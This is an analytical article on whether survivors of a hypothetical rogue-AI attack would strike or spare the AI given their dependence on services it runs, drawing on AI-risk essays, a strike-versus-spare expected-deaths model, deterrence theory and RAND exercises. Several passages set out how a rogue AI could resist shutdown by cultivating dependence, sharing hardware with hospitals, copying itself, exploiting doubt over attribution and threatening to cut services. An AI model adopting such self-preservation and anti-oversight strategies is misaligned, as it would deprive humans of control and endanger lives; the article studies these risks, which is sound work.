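# Would survivors of an AI attack spare the AI systems they depend on?

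## The argument that survivors would spare the AI they rely on

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence systems take control of important decisions and resources away from people. In some accounts, it includes a surprise attack by a rogue AI, for instance with an engineered disease, that kills a large part of humanity. A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside human control and against human interests. The survivors are the governments, armed forces and populations that still function afterwards. Some of those governments would still have working missiles and aircraft. The rogue AI would still need large numbers of computers, which are housed in large buildings that are hard to hide.

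If survivors bombed the buildings that house an attacking AI, they might also cut off hospitals, freight companies and telephone networks that rely on the same computers, or on others on the same power lines. Survivors would need these services badly. Dependence is the harm people would suffer if a service stopped, after using whatever substitutes they have. Protection by dependence is the idea that survivors would spare an attacker because they need what it runs. No such attack has ever happened, so the idea rests on comparison with other events and on reasoning that is much older than AI.

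### What survivors could switch off, cut off or destroy

A data center is a building full of networked computers. When a pharmacist checks a prescription, the machine on the counter usually sends a request over the network to a computer in a data center, which looks up the record and sends back the answer. Some data centers run AI models, many run ordinary services like this one, and some do both.

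An AI model is a very large file of numbers. To use it, operators load the file into the memory of specialized chips, which carry out a huge number of multiplications for each answer. The chips and the equipment that cools them need electricity. If the power fails and the backup generators run out of fuel, the model stops, though the file survives on disk and in any copies elsewhere. Chips are harder to replace than electricity. Hendrycks and colleagues (2023) note in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* that AI development relies on high-end chips called GPUs, which only a small number of actors can acquire in the quantities needed for the most advanced systems, and which governments could track much as they track uranium. They were discussing how to slow AI down, but the same scarcity would make it difficult for a rogue AI to rebuild a destroyed stock of chips, although running a finished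 model takes far fewer chips than developing one.

Survivors would have three broad ways to act against such a system. A shutdown switches it off reversibly. Isolation leaves it running but cuts it off from outside networks, so it can neither send nor receive instructions. A strike physically destroys data centers, power supply or networks, by any weapon. All three can take away a hospital's records along with the AI, but people can restore the records within the same week after a shutdown or isolation, while a strike requires them to build a new data center. A government that would never order a strike might therefore still order isolation, so reluctance to strike does not imply willingness to leave the AI alone.

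How much survivors would suffer by destroying the AI also depends on fallbacks and separability. A fallback is a substitute that keeps an essential service going without the AI, such as manual procedures, older software, or a model that the rogue system has not compromised. Separability is how far survivors can destroy the hostile system while keeping the useful service. If the rogue AI occupies one site and the hospital database is in another city, separability is high and there is hardly a dilemma. If the rogue AI itself dispatches the ambulances, separability is close to zero.

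### From steam engines to the "suicide" of switching off

Samuel Butler, an English writer then farming sheep in New Zealand, made a version of the argument in "Darwin Among the Machines" (reprinted in *Canterbury Pieces*), a June 1863 letter to a Christchurch newspaper. Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life that was evolving much faster than animals and was bound to end up supreme. He called for every machine to be destroyed. If people replied that this was impossible in the present state of affairs, he wrote, their reply would prove that "the mischief is already done" and that their servitude had begun.

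The letter also describes dependence in the other direction. Butler reasoned that machines would treat people kindly because they need people to fuel them, mend them and build their successors. Similarly, a rogue AI that still needs human engineers to keep the grid up has a motive to leave some of them alive, which gives those engineers bargaining power.

Butler reworked the letter in *Erewhon* (1872), a novel about a country that has abolished its advanced machinery. In the chapter *The Machines*, the treatise that started the abolition explains why going back is so hard. Steam power has let the population grow, so suddenly withdrawing it would be like doubling the population overnight with no more food, rather than returning society to the way it lived before steam. This is still about the best short account of why societies depend on technology more than they seem to, since the old way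 of doing things has usually gone by the time anyone wants it back.

The Erewhonians nevertheless destroy every invention of the preceding 271 years, keeping only what is older. The civil war that follows may have halved the population. The novel is not evidence of how real people behave. Butler told Charles Darwin in a letter of 11 May 1872 that he meant the machine chapter to show how a little ingenuity can defend an absurd proposition. But the novel does describe both people who cannot give up their machines and people who do so with appalling loss of life.

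The bluntest statement of the claim comes from the 1995 manifesto of Theodore Kaczynski, the American mathematician turned terrorist whose mail bombs killed three people. The passage reached a wide audience through *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), by Bill Joy, a cofounder of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy had read it in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil and found it deeply troubling. Kaczynski expected people to drift into dependence on machines, rather than surrender power to them or have it seized. People would let machines make more decisions because the results were better, until the decisions needed to keep society running were too complex for any human to make. They could not then turn the machines off, because doing so "would amount to suicide".

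Kaczynski himself did not conclude that people must put up with the machines. Elsewhere in the manifesto he accepted that a sudden breakdown of industrial society would kill many people, and he still urged it. His values were monstrous, but the logic holds. "Suicide" describes the harm of switching the machines off, and whether people would accept that harm also depends on what they expect to suffer if they leave them on.

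### Dependence in the literature on AI risk

Writers on AI have applied the idea of drift to particular institutions. In *What failure looks like*, an influential essay, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019) describes a society that hands large parts of health care, law, business and the military to AI systems because they are useful, and comes to depend on them as it already depends on money and the internet. Hendrycks and colleagues add that AI systems might run energy grids or hold a great deal of unwritten know-how, and that people who have delegated enough of this work may lose the ability to do it themselves, which could make shutdown "not just disruptive, but potentially impossible". Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) similarly argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, a law article on states' duty to regulate AI, that shutting down AI built into power grids, communication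 networks and global finance might disrupt civilization.

"Impossible" is a slippery word here. A switch that nobody dares to press still works. Oliver Sourbut's *Can’t we just unplug it?* is more careful about this. Sourbut wrote it after officials at the British foreign ministry asked him that question, and he sorts the obstacles into six properties, any of which can be enough to make a system very hard to unplug:

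| Property | What makes the system hard to unplug |
|---|---|
| Rapidity | It gains power faster than people can react |
| Imperceptibility | People do not notice its power or its harmful aims until too late |
| Robustness | It has many points of failure, and people must find and hit them all |
| Dependence | Some or all people benefit from its continued operation |
| Defence | It can act against those who try, or deter them |
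| Expansionism | It copies itself, spreads or grows |

Of these six, dependence affects whether people want to stop the system, while the others mostly affect whether they can stop it, or can do so in time. (Deterrence does some of both, since a threat can make people less willing to act.) Sourbut compares a system people depend on to a bank that is "too big to fail", and gives two reasons why dependence protects it. Removing the system damages other things of value, which makes removal less attractive to everyone. Each of those things is also valuable to somebody in particular, who then has a motive to resist, which is why he asks who the "we" is in "can't we just unplug it". He expected dependence to be the first of the six to matter in practice, and thought emotional attachment to AI companions might count for as much as economic need.

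These authors also propose remedies, so they do not think dependence is fixed. Sourbut suggests that societies avoid relying on unproven systems or plan in advance how to relieve the harm of shutting one down. Hendrycks and colleagues would keep AI out of critical infrastructure and other settings where a shutdown would do great harm. They also want the major powers to build a shared international off-switch, and cloud companies to switch off only the parts of their systems that a rogue AI is using. That last proposal works only where separability is high.

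### "Takeover Not Required"

The fullest argument that people would fail to shut AI down is *Takeover Not Required*, an essay about the period before any disaster. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence, published it in a series that presents its authors' own views. The essay rejects the confident reply that humanity "can just shut it down". It calls this a "fabricated option", meaning something that is physically possible but that nobody should expect to happen.

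The argument starts from the premise that companies adopt whatever AI works. In 2016 Google used an AI from its DeepMind subsidiary to cut the energy needed to cool its servers by 40 percent, and everyone soon treats a gain like that as the baseline for their plans. The most powerful AI at any time will tend to be the one that performs best on the widest range of tasks, so businesses will also be using it in the most places. If a system ever becomes able to threaten humanity, it will probably already be running much of the economy.

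The essay also argues that competition weakens human oversight of AI. It imagines two investment firms with equally good trading AIs. One employs a team to understand each recommendation before acting on it, while the other follows the AI blindly and makes hundreds or thousands more trades a day. If the AI trades better than people, the second firm makes far more money. Careful users therefore lose to those who run AI systems they do not understand.

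The essay's central argument is about the shutdown itself. Servers can be switched off, but doing so on a large scale takes agreement, and no authority exists that rival parties and rival states would all believe. According to the essay, when Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government briefly considered cutting electric power across the country for two minutes as a tribute. Critics protested that this would cost tens of millions of dollars and endanger lives, and President Hoover instead led a voluntary one-minute dimming of lights. The essay also cites real blackouts, which caused as many as 90 deaths in the northeastern United States in 2003 and some 700 in Texas in 2021. Anyone asking the public to accept such losses on purpose would meet organized opposition.

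Last, the essay describes how reliance on AI becomes harder to reverse. A hospital adopts AI and goes from saving one hundred lives a week to saving two hundred. If it later proposes to remove the AI, everyone sees the hospital as choosing to let a hundred patients die each week, even though its old standard was acceptable a year earlier. With each generation of AI, people would lose more by unplugging it, while the evidence of danger stays ambiguous enough for respectable experts to disagree.

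The Edison story is weak support for this argument. The blackout would only have been a gesture, so almost any disruption was enough to rule it out, and the essay concedes that people have stronger motives to defend themselves than to honor an inventor. The hospital example is better because it explains why a disruption that people accepted a few years ago can become intolerable. But the whole argument still depends on people being able to doubt that the danger is real.

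### Fallback as the missing variable

Sienicki and Sienicki give a more qualified account in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October 2026). They examine how each safeguard against an AI catastrophe might fail, but do not estimate probabilities. The off-switch argument, they write, assumes that people can identify the danger in time, trace it to components within their reach, and interrupt it without creating a worse hazard. They think these assumptions hold in many settings, but less well when the harmful activity spans several data centers, organizations and countries, because stopping one instance then stops the others only if they rely on it or someone can interrupt them too.

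On dependence they draw a distinction that the older writers blurred. An organization can keep full legal authority over a system, and physical access to it, and still find it harder and harder to intervene because it has no workable alternative. Its formal control is intact and its effective control has weakened. They add that this outcome is not inevitable: independent fallback systems, staff who still know the work and rehearsed procedures for switching over all reduce the cost of interruption. They gather the relevant factors in one expression,

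C = f(L, O, A, I, D, B)

where C is the capacity to intervene, L the ability to locate the harmful process, O how well people can observe it, A whether anyone has effective authority to act, I the ability to isolate or interrupt the parts, D the dependence of important functions on the system, and B the available fallback. They give f no particular form and measure none of its terms, so the expression is a checklist and yields no predictions. Its use is in setting D and B side by side. Two countries can rely on AI equally for their ambulances and be in quite different positions, if one of them still has dispatchers who can work by radio and paper map.

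Sienicki and Sienicki warn that a fallback helps only if it is independent of the failure it is meant to cover. This matters for survivors because a backup model in the same building or on the same network may fail along with the system it backs up, or may be under the same rogue control.

### After the catastrophe

Nearly all of this literature is about a society that is still intact and arguing over a danger that may or may not be real. In the weeks after an attack, survivors would have stronger reasons both to shut the AI down and to keep it running.

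Survivors would find it harder to cope without AI systems because the fallbacks depend partly on people. Normally, a hospital that loses its software can switch to paper and borrow staff from the next county. After mass deaths, the nurses who remember the paper system and the technicians who could repair the machines may be dead. Some needs would shrink, since there would be fewer people to feed from existing stocks and much of what data centers do, such as advertising and entertainment, would no longer matter. Survivors would rely on fewer services, but each would be harder to replace than before.

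An attack would also strengthen the evidence that AI is dangerous, which weakens the MIRI essay's strongest point. Seven hundred deaths is too many for the public to accept to avert a threat that half of them think is imaginary. People might well accept that many after an attack that had already killed a large part of humanity, though a long blackout across a stricken continent would kill many more than the Texas blackout did. But the attack is strong evidence only if survivors can tell that an AI caused it. An engineered disease might not be traceable to its maker, and survivors might blame a rival state or a natural outbreak, with encouragement from the AI. They may also know that an AI did it without knowing which one, or where its copies are. Even if they were certain which AI was responsible, a strike could not undo the deaths, so it would be worthwhile, roughly speaking, only if it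 prevented more further harm than it caused.

The essay supposes that a shutdown needs near-unanimous consent, but a strike may need only one government with missiles. Dependence protects a data center only from people who depend on it. A state whose hospitals use other computers has little such reason to spare a data center abroad, though it might fear retaliation from the owners. But one government acting alone could not eliminate a rogue AI with copies in many countries.

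How the dependence arose also matters. Butler, Kaczynski and the MIRI essay all describe dependence that arose because people adopted useful machines for their own reasons. Commerce determined which machines those were, so there is no reason to expect this dependence to protect the particular chips that a rogue AI needs. An AI that deliberately cultivated dependence could protect itself better by taking on the services whose loss would kill people soonest, running them on the same hardware as itself, and letting the alternatives decay. It could even create the need, as the AI Sable does in a recent takeover story. One reader, commenting on *Can’t we just unplug it?*, expected an AI to inherit infrastructure that people already could not bear to unplug, then wait for a war or a pandemic before using it. But cultivating dependence takes time and leaves evidence. Survivors who discovered it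 would have to ask what the AI meant to do with them once it no longer needed their tolerance.

Protection by dependence applies only where survivors could destroy the AI, expect that destroying it would help, and hold back because of what they would lose. Survivors may instead leave the AI running because they are unable to destroy it. They may lack the weapons or be unable to find the copies, or the AI may have taken over their command systems. Druzin and colleagues, for example, describe an AI that spreads duplicates of itself across the internet until no central switch can turn it off. A case in which people left a dangerous machine running therefore supports the idea only if they had a real chance to stop it.

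The strongest argument for hesitation is that a strike would do immediate, certain and visible harm, while its benefits would be delayed and doubtful. Patients in the striker's own cities would die within the week, and officials would know roughly how many. The AI might never attack again even if it were spared. Backup systems that had seemed adequate in planning would have lost their staff, and a capable AI would have made sure that nobody could cut it off without disrupting the water supply. It could also offer terms and keep them for as long as it needed to. Leaders of exhausted populations would find reasons to wait for better information. Each week of waiting would deepen their reliance on the AI, which could use the time to put itself beyond the reach of any strike.

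The case against this argument is that survivors would have little reason to value services run by an attacker that has killed a large part of humanity and can do it again, because those services last only as long as it chooses to provide them. People endure terrible deprivation in war and still attack the enemy's factories, and after a catastrophe survivors would already be going without much of what a strike would take away. Most essential services are older than AI, and crude versions without AI could keep many people alive. Much of the useful computing would be in buildings the rogue AI does not occupy, so governments could strike some sites, isolate others and keep the rest. A strike would require only a few armed governments, perhaps one, to decide that waiting was more dangerous than attacking.

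## A model of the survivors' choice

Survivors thinking about a strike would have to compare two sets of deaths. They would prevent some by weakening the AI before it attacked again, and they would cause others by stopping the services that share its computers and power lines. A simple model of the choice needs four quantities:

- q, the chance that the AI attacks again if survivors spare it
- L, the number of people a second attack would kill
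- s, the share of that danger which a strike would remove
- K, the number of people who would die because services stop

If survivors spare the AI, they lose q × L lives on average. A strike prevents a share s of those deaths and causes K others, so it saves lives on balance when

q × s × L > K

Nobody knows the real values, so these numbers are only illustrative. Suppose that four billion people survive the first attack, and that the AI has a 30 percent chance of attacking again and killing everyone. Sparing it would then mean 1.2 billion expected deaths. A strike that halves the chance of a second attack would save 600 million expected lives, so it would be well worth making even if 200 million people died from losing the AI's services. But if the strike cuts that chance by only a tenth, to 27 percent, it would save 120 million expected lives, fewer than the 200 million lost, and survivors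 would do better to hold back.

This table gives the break-even value of K, in millions of lives, for the same four billion survivors. A strike is worthwhile if it would cause fewer deaths than this.

| Chance of a second attack | Strike removes 10% of the danger | Strike removes 50% | Strike removes 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 200 | 360 |
| 30% | 120 | 600 | 1,080 |
| 60% | 240 | 1,200 | 2,160 |

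Dependence therefore protects an AI best when a strike would also be ineffective. In the middle row, an AI that a strike would nearly eliminate is safe only if more than a billion people would die without its services. An AI with so many copies that a strike removes a tenth of the danger needs only a ninth as many people to depend on it for survival. Copying files is much easier than making a billion people dependent. Vox points out that models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run across multiple data centers. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a study from the American research institute RAND, left out strikes on power and computing hardware because they looked difficult to carry out worldwide.

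The inequality leaves out deaths that a strike would cause in other ways, such as by starting a war with the country whose data centers it hit. It also counts some people twice, since anyone who dies when a hospital closes cannot die again in a second attack. Counting each person once gives a slightly different condition:

q × s × L > K × (1 − q × (1 − s))

This raises the break-even K from 600 million to about 706 million for the stronger strike, and from 120 million to about 164 million for the weaker one. With K at 200 million, both answers stay the same, so the simpler version is enough.

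### Doubt, delay and threats to cut off services

The example assumes that survivors know who attacked them. If they are only partly sure, they must multiply the benefit of a strike by their confidence in the culprit's identity, while K stays the same. The break-even confidence is only one in three for a strike that halves the danger, but it rises to 83 percent for a strike that removes a fifth of it, and an engineered disease may never yield evidence that strong. Doubt and copying therefore reinforce each other, so an AI could be fairly safe without being completely hidden or indestructible.

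Survivors benefit if the AI's sites are separable, because they can then strike some and spare others. Suppose that most of the danger comes from sites that run little else, and that striking them removes 40 percent of the danger and causes 20 million deaths. Other sites also run hospital and freight systems, and striking those as well removes a further 10 percent of the danger and causes another 180 million deaths. Striking everything saves 400 million lives on balance, as before. Striking only the first group saves 460 million, and survivors could try to isolate the rest. But this assumes that each site holds a separate share of the danger. If one remaining copy of the AI can rebuild the whole system, destroying nine copies in ten removes much less than nine-tenths of the danger, and a sensible AI would keep a copy at a site that hospitals depend on.

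Waiting can lower K if people use the time to build fallbacks. Suppose the 30 percent chance of a second attack is spread evenly over a year, so that about 25 percentage points remain after two months. If two months of work cut K from 200 million to 80 million, a strike then saves 500 million lives and causes 80 million deaths. The net saving is 420 million lives, slightly more than the 400 million from striking at once. But if the AI spends those months copying itself, so that a strike removes 40 percent of the danger instead of half, the net saving falls to 320 million, and striking at once would have been better.

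Waiting can also raise K. Slantchev's university lecture notes, *National Security Strategy* (2014), describe how an opponent can wear down a deterrent by "salami tactics", taking steps that are each too small to provoke a response. An AI could do much the same by offering to run one more town's water supply each week. No single offer would justify a war, but by the end of the year a strike might no longer be worthwhile.

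The AI might also threaten to cut off services itself. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) defines a threat as a declaration that one will do, if the occasion arises, what one would "manifestly prefer not to do". He suggests "warning" for cases in which the speaker would want to do it anyway. If human engineers still run the AI's power plants, starving those engineers would hurt the AI, and survivors may doubt that it would carry out the threat. If the AI no longer needs anyone, survivors should believe the threat, but they should also wonder how long it will keep providing services to people it has no use for.

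That suspicion reduces the harm survivors expect a strike to cause. Suppose they think there is a 60 percent chance that the AI will soon cut off the services whatever they do. A strike then accounts for only 40 percent of the harm, and K falls from 200 million to 80 million. Even the weak strike, which saves 120 million lives, now does more good than harm. An AI that threatens to withhold services may therefore weaken its own protection by reminding people how unreliable those services are.

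The AI would be better off if it didn't need to threaten anyone. Schelling's *The Art of Commitment* retells a scene from Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*, in which a bomb-maker walks past the London police with explosives and a trigger in his pocket. He is safe because they believe he would use them. An AI whose chips also control the water pumps doesn't need anyone to believe it would carry out a threat, because anyone who bombs the chips stops the pumps.

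Leaders may also give more weight to the certain, immediate deaths from a strike than to the uncertain, later deaths it would prevent. In the original example, a leader who gives a certain death now more than three times the weight of an expected death later will not strike. But a second attack that killed everyone would also prevent future generations from existing, and a leader who cares about them would put the loss far above four billion lives. The model cannot predict which of these concerns would matter more to an exhausted cabinet.

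### How many governments decide

Several governments might be able to strike, since nine states have nuclear weapons today. If all nine survived the attack and each independently held back with probability 0.8, the chance that all of them held back would be 0.8 to the ninth power, or about 0.13. The AI would face an 87 percent chance of a strike from at least one government, even though each would probably leave it alone.

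The governments' decisions would not be independent, because they would see much of the same evidence, rely on some of the same services, and watch each other closely. Suppose the evidence is equally likely to be clear or murky, and each state holds back with probability 0.65 if it is clear and 0.95 if it is murky. Each state still holds back 80 percent of the time overall, but the chance that all nine do so rises from 13 to about 33 percent. If they all followed the same government's lead, the chance would be 80 percent.

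States also have a reason to leave the destruction of a rogue AI to someone else. It is a public good, meaning that everybody benefits whether or not they helped. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer 1983) shows that the benefit depends on how individual efforts combine. Under a "best-shot" rule only the largest single effort counts, as when one country's missiles could destroy the AI. Under a "weakest-link" rule only the smallest counts, as when a chain of dikes protects a town and the lowest one determines whether it floods. People usually supply too little of a public good, and Hirshleifer showed that the shortfall is worse under the best-shot rule, because each can hope that another will act. They do better under the weakest-link rule, because nobody can count on others to make up for their own neglect.

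Adding more armed states can make it more likely that none of them strikes. Suppose that one state's strike is enough to destroy the AI, and that the state that strikes suffers losses equal to a third of what it gains from the AI's destruction, perhaps because the AI or the data centers' owners retaliate. A state is then indifferent between striking and waiting when there is a one-in-three chance that none of the others will strike. If every state holds back with the probability that keeps the others indifferent, two states each hold back with probability 0.33, and both fail to strike about 11 percent of the time. Nine states each hold back with probability 0.87, and all fail to strike about 29 percent of the time. If each state instead held back with a fixed probability of 0.8, adding states would make inaction less likely.

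However, one state's strike may not be enough. If the AI has copies in nine countries and any one copy could rebuild the rest, all nine countries have to act, and the weakest-link rule applies. Hirshleifer thought disasters tend to come close to this condition, and that this explains why people behave so unselfishly in them. Harrison and Hirshleifer tested the theory in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989) and found the least free riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under the best-shot rule.

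This helps survivors only if they all want the AI gone. The weakest-link rule also gives every country a veto, and a country whose ambulances depend on the AI may prefer to keep it. The AI would then need to make only one country dependent on it, as long as the others were unwilling to bomb that country's data centers.

Schelling describes another obstacle, using the example of a robber with six bullets who holds up twenty men. The men can overwhelm him if they are willing to lose six. But if he says he will shoot whoever moves first, they may all stay where they are unless they find a way to move together, and he can prevent that by threatening to shoot any two who talk. An AI could likewise threaten to cut off the first country to launch a missile. Governments would have to coordinate their response over networks that the AI might be monitoring.

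Some governments might instead be too quick to strike, because others would bear most of the harm. Suppose a country has 100 million people and its hospitals do not use the AI's computers. The weak strike in the original example saves 120 million lives worldwide but kills 200 million people, so it does more harm than good overall. In this country, however, it saves an expected three million lives and kills no one. The country's leaders will launch it unless they care about foreigners or fear retaliation.

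### Threats that would hurt the people who made them

Governments could threaten to destroy every large data center if an AI attacked, but the threat might not deter it. Slantchev says the biggest problem with threats is that the side making one may have no incentive to carry it out once it has failed. An AI able to plan such an attack could also work out how many people the survivors would lose by retaliating, and if the number were 200 million, it may expect them not to.

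Schelling insists that a threat can work even if carrying it out would hurt the threatener more than the victim, as when a pedestrian stops a truck by walking out in front of it. The other side has to believe the threat, and a threatener can make it believable by giving up the ability to back down. Slantchev lists several ways to do this, including automatic retaliation, handing the decision to someone more willing to carry out the threat, and "burning bridges", which means destroying one's own line of retreat. In a worked example, a state in a crisis expects a payoff of −0.2 if it keeps the option of backing down and +1 if it visibly gives that option up, because its opponent then yields. A government could in principle build a system that automatically wrecked its data centers after a mass-casualty attack. But Slantchev notes that any such system might go off by mistake. A natural epidemic,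 for example, might trigger this one by being mistaken for an attack.

This reasoning leaves out that survivors would strike to prevent a second attack as well as to punish the first. When q × s × L exceeds K, they gain by striking, so their announcement is a warning in Schelling's sense. They need to show the AI that their figures are right, but they do not need to bind themselves to strike. The commitment problem arises when q × s × L does not exceed K, because the AI is unlikely to attack again or is too widely copied for a strike to do much good. A strike would then be mostly revenge. Building fallbacks in advance would help in both cases by lowering K, since survivors would lose less by taking revenge and would more often gain by striking to prevent another attack.

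An AI that wanted to survive would therefore try to convince people that it had finished killing, which gives it a commitment problem of its own. Schelling observes that a country about to acquire an irresistible surprise weapon may have good reason to renounce it, if it can find a way, before a frightened enemy strikes while it still can. An AI that had just killed billions of people would find it very hard to make such a promise believable, and no court or police force could enforce it. The AI's fear of a strike could also raise q, because if it expects survivors to attack as soon as they are ready, however well it behaves, it has a strong reason to attack first.

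The AI could not safely assume that survivors would calculate whether striking was in their interest. Schelling thought that some threats need no special effort to make them credible, and his main example is defense of the homeland. When Churchill said that the British would fight on the beaches, nobody supposed that he had first calculated whether it was the right policy. Schelling also wrote that even a responsible government finds it hard "to guarantee its own moderation in every circumstance". Survivors who had just lost half their country's people might well strike even if, according to the model, they would be better off not doing so.

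Economists have studied a similar problem in banking. Governments say they will not rescue reckless banks, then rescue them because letting them fail would hurt everyone else. Chari and Kehoe, in *Bailouts, Time Inconsistency, and Optimal Regulation*, show that a government that could commit itself in advance would do best to leave failing firms to their creditors. A government that cannot is tempted to buy up the firms' debts, and managers who foresee the rescue have less reason to be careful. Similarly, an AI that expects survivors to spare it has less reason to refrain from attacking.

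*Too many to fail*, a working paper from the Bank of England, comes closest to the survivors' case. It argues that a regulator can let a few banks fail because the surviving banks can buy them, but will rescue some or all if many fail together. This gives banks an incentive to take the same risks. Farhi and Tirole (2012), in *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts*, reach a similar result for banks that all fund long-term loans with short-term borrowing. Once every bank does this, the authorities "have little choice but intervening". In both cases the government has to intervene because the failing banks lack substitutes. If three unrelated AI models ran a country's hospitals and one turned hostile, the other two could take over. But survivors would have nothing to switch to if every hospital had chosen the same model, which could happen without any AI planning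 it.

The comparison with bank bailouts is limited because a spared AI may kill everyone, while a rescued bank may gamble again at the taxpayers' expense. A government can also dismiss a bank's managers and keep its branches open, but survivors might not be able to remove what made an AI dangerous and keep the services they depend on.

### The claim that 90 percent of Americans would die

K is the only one of the four quantities for which people have offered figures for a real country. The most famous is that up to 90 percent of Americans would die within a year of a nationwide blackout. It comes from the debate over electromagnetic pulse, or EMP, a burst of energy from a nuclear explosion high above the ground that can damage electronics and power lines over a huge area. (Vermeer considers using such a pulse against a rogue AI, on condition that it would hurt the AI more than humanity.)

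Writers usually credit the figure to the EMP Commission, an expert panel that the US Congress created in October 2000. James Woolsey, a former head of the CIA, testified that the commission's 2008 report dealt briefly with two estimates, two-thirds of the population and 90 percent, according to Power Magazine. In Physics Today's *Could an electric armageddon bring civilization to a cold dark halt*, Woolsey and a coauthor again attribute "up to 90%" to the commission. Holston (2024), writing about Chinese hypersonic weapons, also credits the commission with the figure.

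*Threat Posed by Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Attack* (2008), the transcript of a House Armed Services Committee hearing that July, shows that the 90 percent figure came from a novel. Roscoe Bartlett, a congressman from Maryland, had read *One Second After* before it was published. In the novel, a single warhead over Nebraska shuts down the country's infrastructure, and a year later 90 percent of Americans are dead. Bartlett asked whether this was realistic. William Graham, the commission's chairman, answered that "we think that is in the correct range". He added that nobody had experienced such a loss, and reasoned that a basically rural economy could support perhaps 30 million people, a tenth of the population at the time.

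Graham's estimate is a rough guess about how many people the land could feed without modern technology. The United States had about 50 million people in 1880, before electric grids, which would suggest a survival rate nearer 17 percent than 10. But Americans in 1880 had horses, hand tools and the skills to use them, and Butler's point about lost ways of living applies fully to their descendants. The estimate also makes little allowance for foreign aid, stored grain or any repair of the grid during the year.

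Frankel, Scouras and De Simone (2015), in *Assessing the Risk of Catastrophic Cyber Attack*, call the two-thirds figure unfounded and stress that the commission wrote about what an attack could do and never predicted what it would do. Frankel had been the commission's executive director and Scouras a member of its staff. Other insiders were gloomier. In The National Interest's *Millions of Americans Could Die*, one of them, Wood, puts the commission's estimate of deaths from a blackout of more than a year at "tens of millions, perhaps a great deal more", and expects most Americans to die.

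The power might not stay off for a year. The Space Review argues that the grid outside the area of the strongest pulse would probably suffer little damage and could come back after a short outage. At the hearing, Graham contrasted a pulse with the blackout of 2003, when protective equipment worked as designed and engineers restored power to the northeastern states within two days. He wanted a grid that, if it failed, could be restored before people began to die for lack of power. The death toll from any outage depends heavily on its length, so a value of K is meaningful only if it is tied to how long the services will be gone.

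If the 90 percent figure were right and applied to the whole world, it would settle the survivors' choice in favor of sparing the AI. In the original example, K would be 3.6 billion, three times what survivors expect to lose by sparing the AI, so even a strike that removed all the danger would leave them worse off. But the figure is for a whole country losing its electricity, along with many of its vehicles and control systems. Survivors who bombed a few dozen data centers and left the grid standing would lose much less, and no recorded loss of a data center has done harm on anything like that scale. At most, the figure is a reason not to destroy an entire continent's power supply to shut down the AI.

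No one has a reliable way to calculate a better number. Frankel and colleagues report that the commission asked two teams, one at a federal center for modeling infrastructure and the other at the University of Virginia, to estimate the economic damage from the same kind of pulse. Their estimates differed by almost a factor of ten, and no one found out why. Frankel and colleagues also warn against assuming the worst for each component and adding up the results, since the total may describe a very unlikely event. The AI that ran the services might have the best data on what would fail without it, but survivors could not trust its estimate. If the survivors' own experts disagreed as much as the two teams did, with one putting K at 100 million and the other at a billion, they would give opposite advice about the strike that halves the danger.

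## RAND's 2025 exercises and study of emergency options

American officials have practiced responding to a rogue AI attack, though one far smaller than the catastrophe considered here. In October 2025 RAND published a report on four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, in which players advised the president while AI agents took over machines around the world. Vermeer, one of the report's four authors, published the study of extreme countermeasures in November. The exercises show what officials ask for when an AI has infiltrated systems they need, and the study examines whether some of the most drastic responses would work.

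### The Robot Insurgency exercises

Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, describe each run as a two-hour discussion that required no preparation. Participants played members of the Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the US president in a security crisis, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor. An expert briefed the group and answered questions. The players then discussed courses of action that, in the scenario, their staffs had drawn up, and recommended a response. RAND set the scenario 12 to 18 months in the future and told players to assume that technology and world politics had hardly changed.

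The scenario begins with a huge cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power plants. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, similar attacks are under way in other countries, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the game, players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread through digital systems worldwide and have begun taking over factories. They do not communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

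RAND held the four runs over two months, starting in spring 2025. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former US government officials, including some former deputy secretaries, and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The third run had one official among its 12 players, while all 11 players in the fourth were officials.

### Unplugging services to protect them

In every run, players wanted to shut down machines that the attacker might have infected and to isolate critical infrastructure from attack. They asked for a list of systems to disconnect, most vulnerable first. None was available, so they used the Department of Homeland Security's general categories of critical infrastructure instead.

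The players mainly wanted to protect infrastructure by taking it offline before the attacker reached it. If operators disconnect a water plant in time and run it by hand, the town still has water. Dependence was therefore a reason to act quickly, the opposite of what protection by dependence predicts. But this reasoning holds only if the plant can run by hand, and the players seem to have known this, since they were interested in manual backups. Some also wanted shutdown switches physically built into machines, because a compromised machine might ignore an order sent over the network.

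Players preferred a targeted shutdown to a general one, and in all four runs they questioned whether the United States could carry out a general shutdown. To do so, the government would need to know which computer-controlled machines were in use and where. It would also need help at short notice from the companies that make and operate them, some of which are foreign.

Later work supports these doubts. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, conclude that American officials could not quickly and lawfully cut the power to an AI that had escaped its operator's control. They point to two recent events in which data centers lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. Britain's Cabinet Office said in September 2026 that the country "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*). Legal obstacles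 would matter less after a mass-casualty attack, and Colgan and colleagues accept that governments might quickly disregard them in a civilizational emergency. But the backup generators would still be running, so the AI might survive even if the survivors were willing to shut it down.

The players also worried that their emergency measures would have large social and economic side effects. They could not say how large, and asked for estimates. They wanted shutdown plans that would avoid "catastrophic impacts on U.S. residents". In the second half of every run, when they expected the AI to have compromised much of the country's infrastructure beyond easy recovery, they asked for backup systems that could take over finance, food and health care. Smith and colleagues do not report that anyone proposed leaving the AI alone to keep these services going. The players treated dependence as a problem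 for planners to solve, which is easier in an exercise because nobody has to go without these services while waiting for backups.

### Acting before the culprit is known

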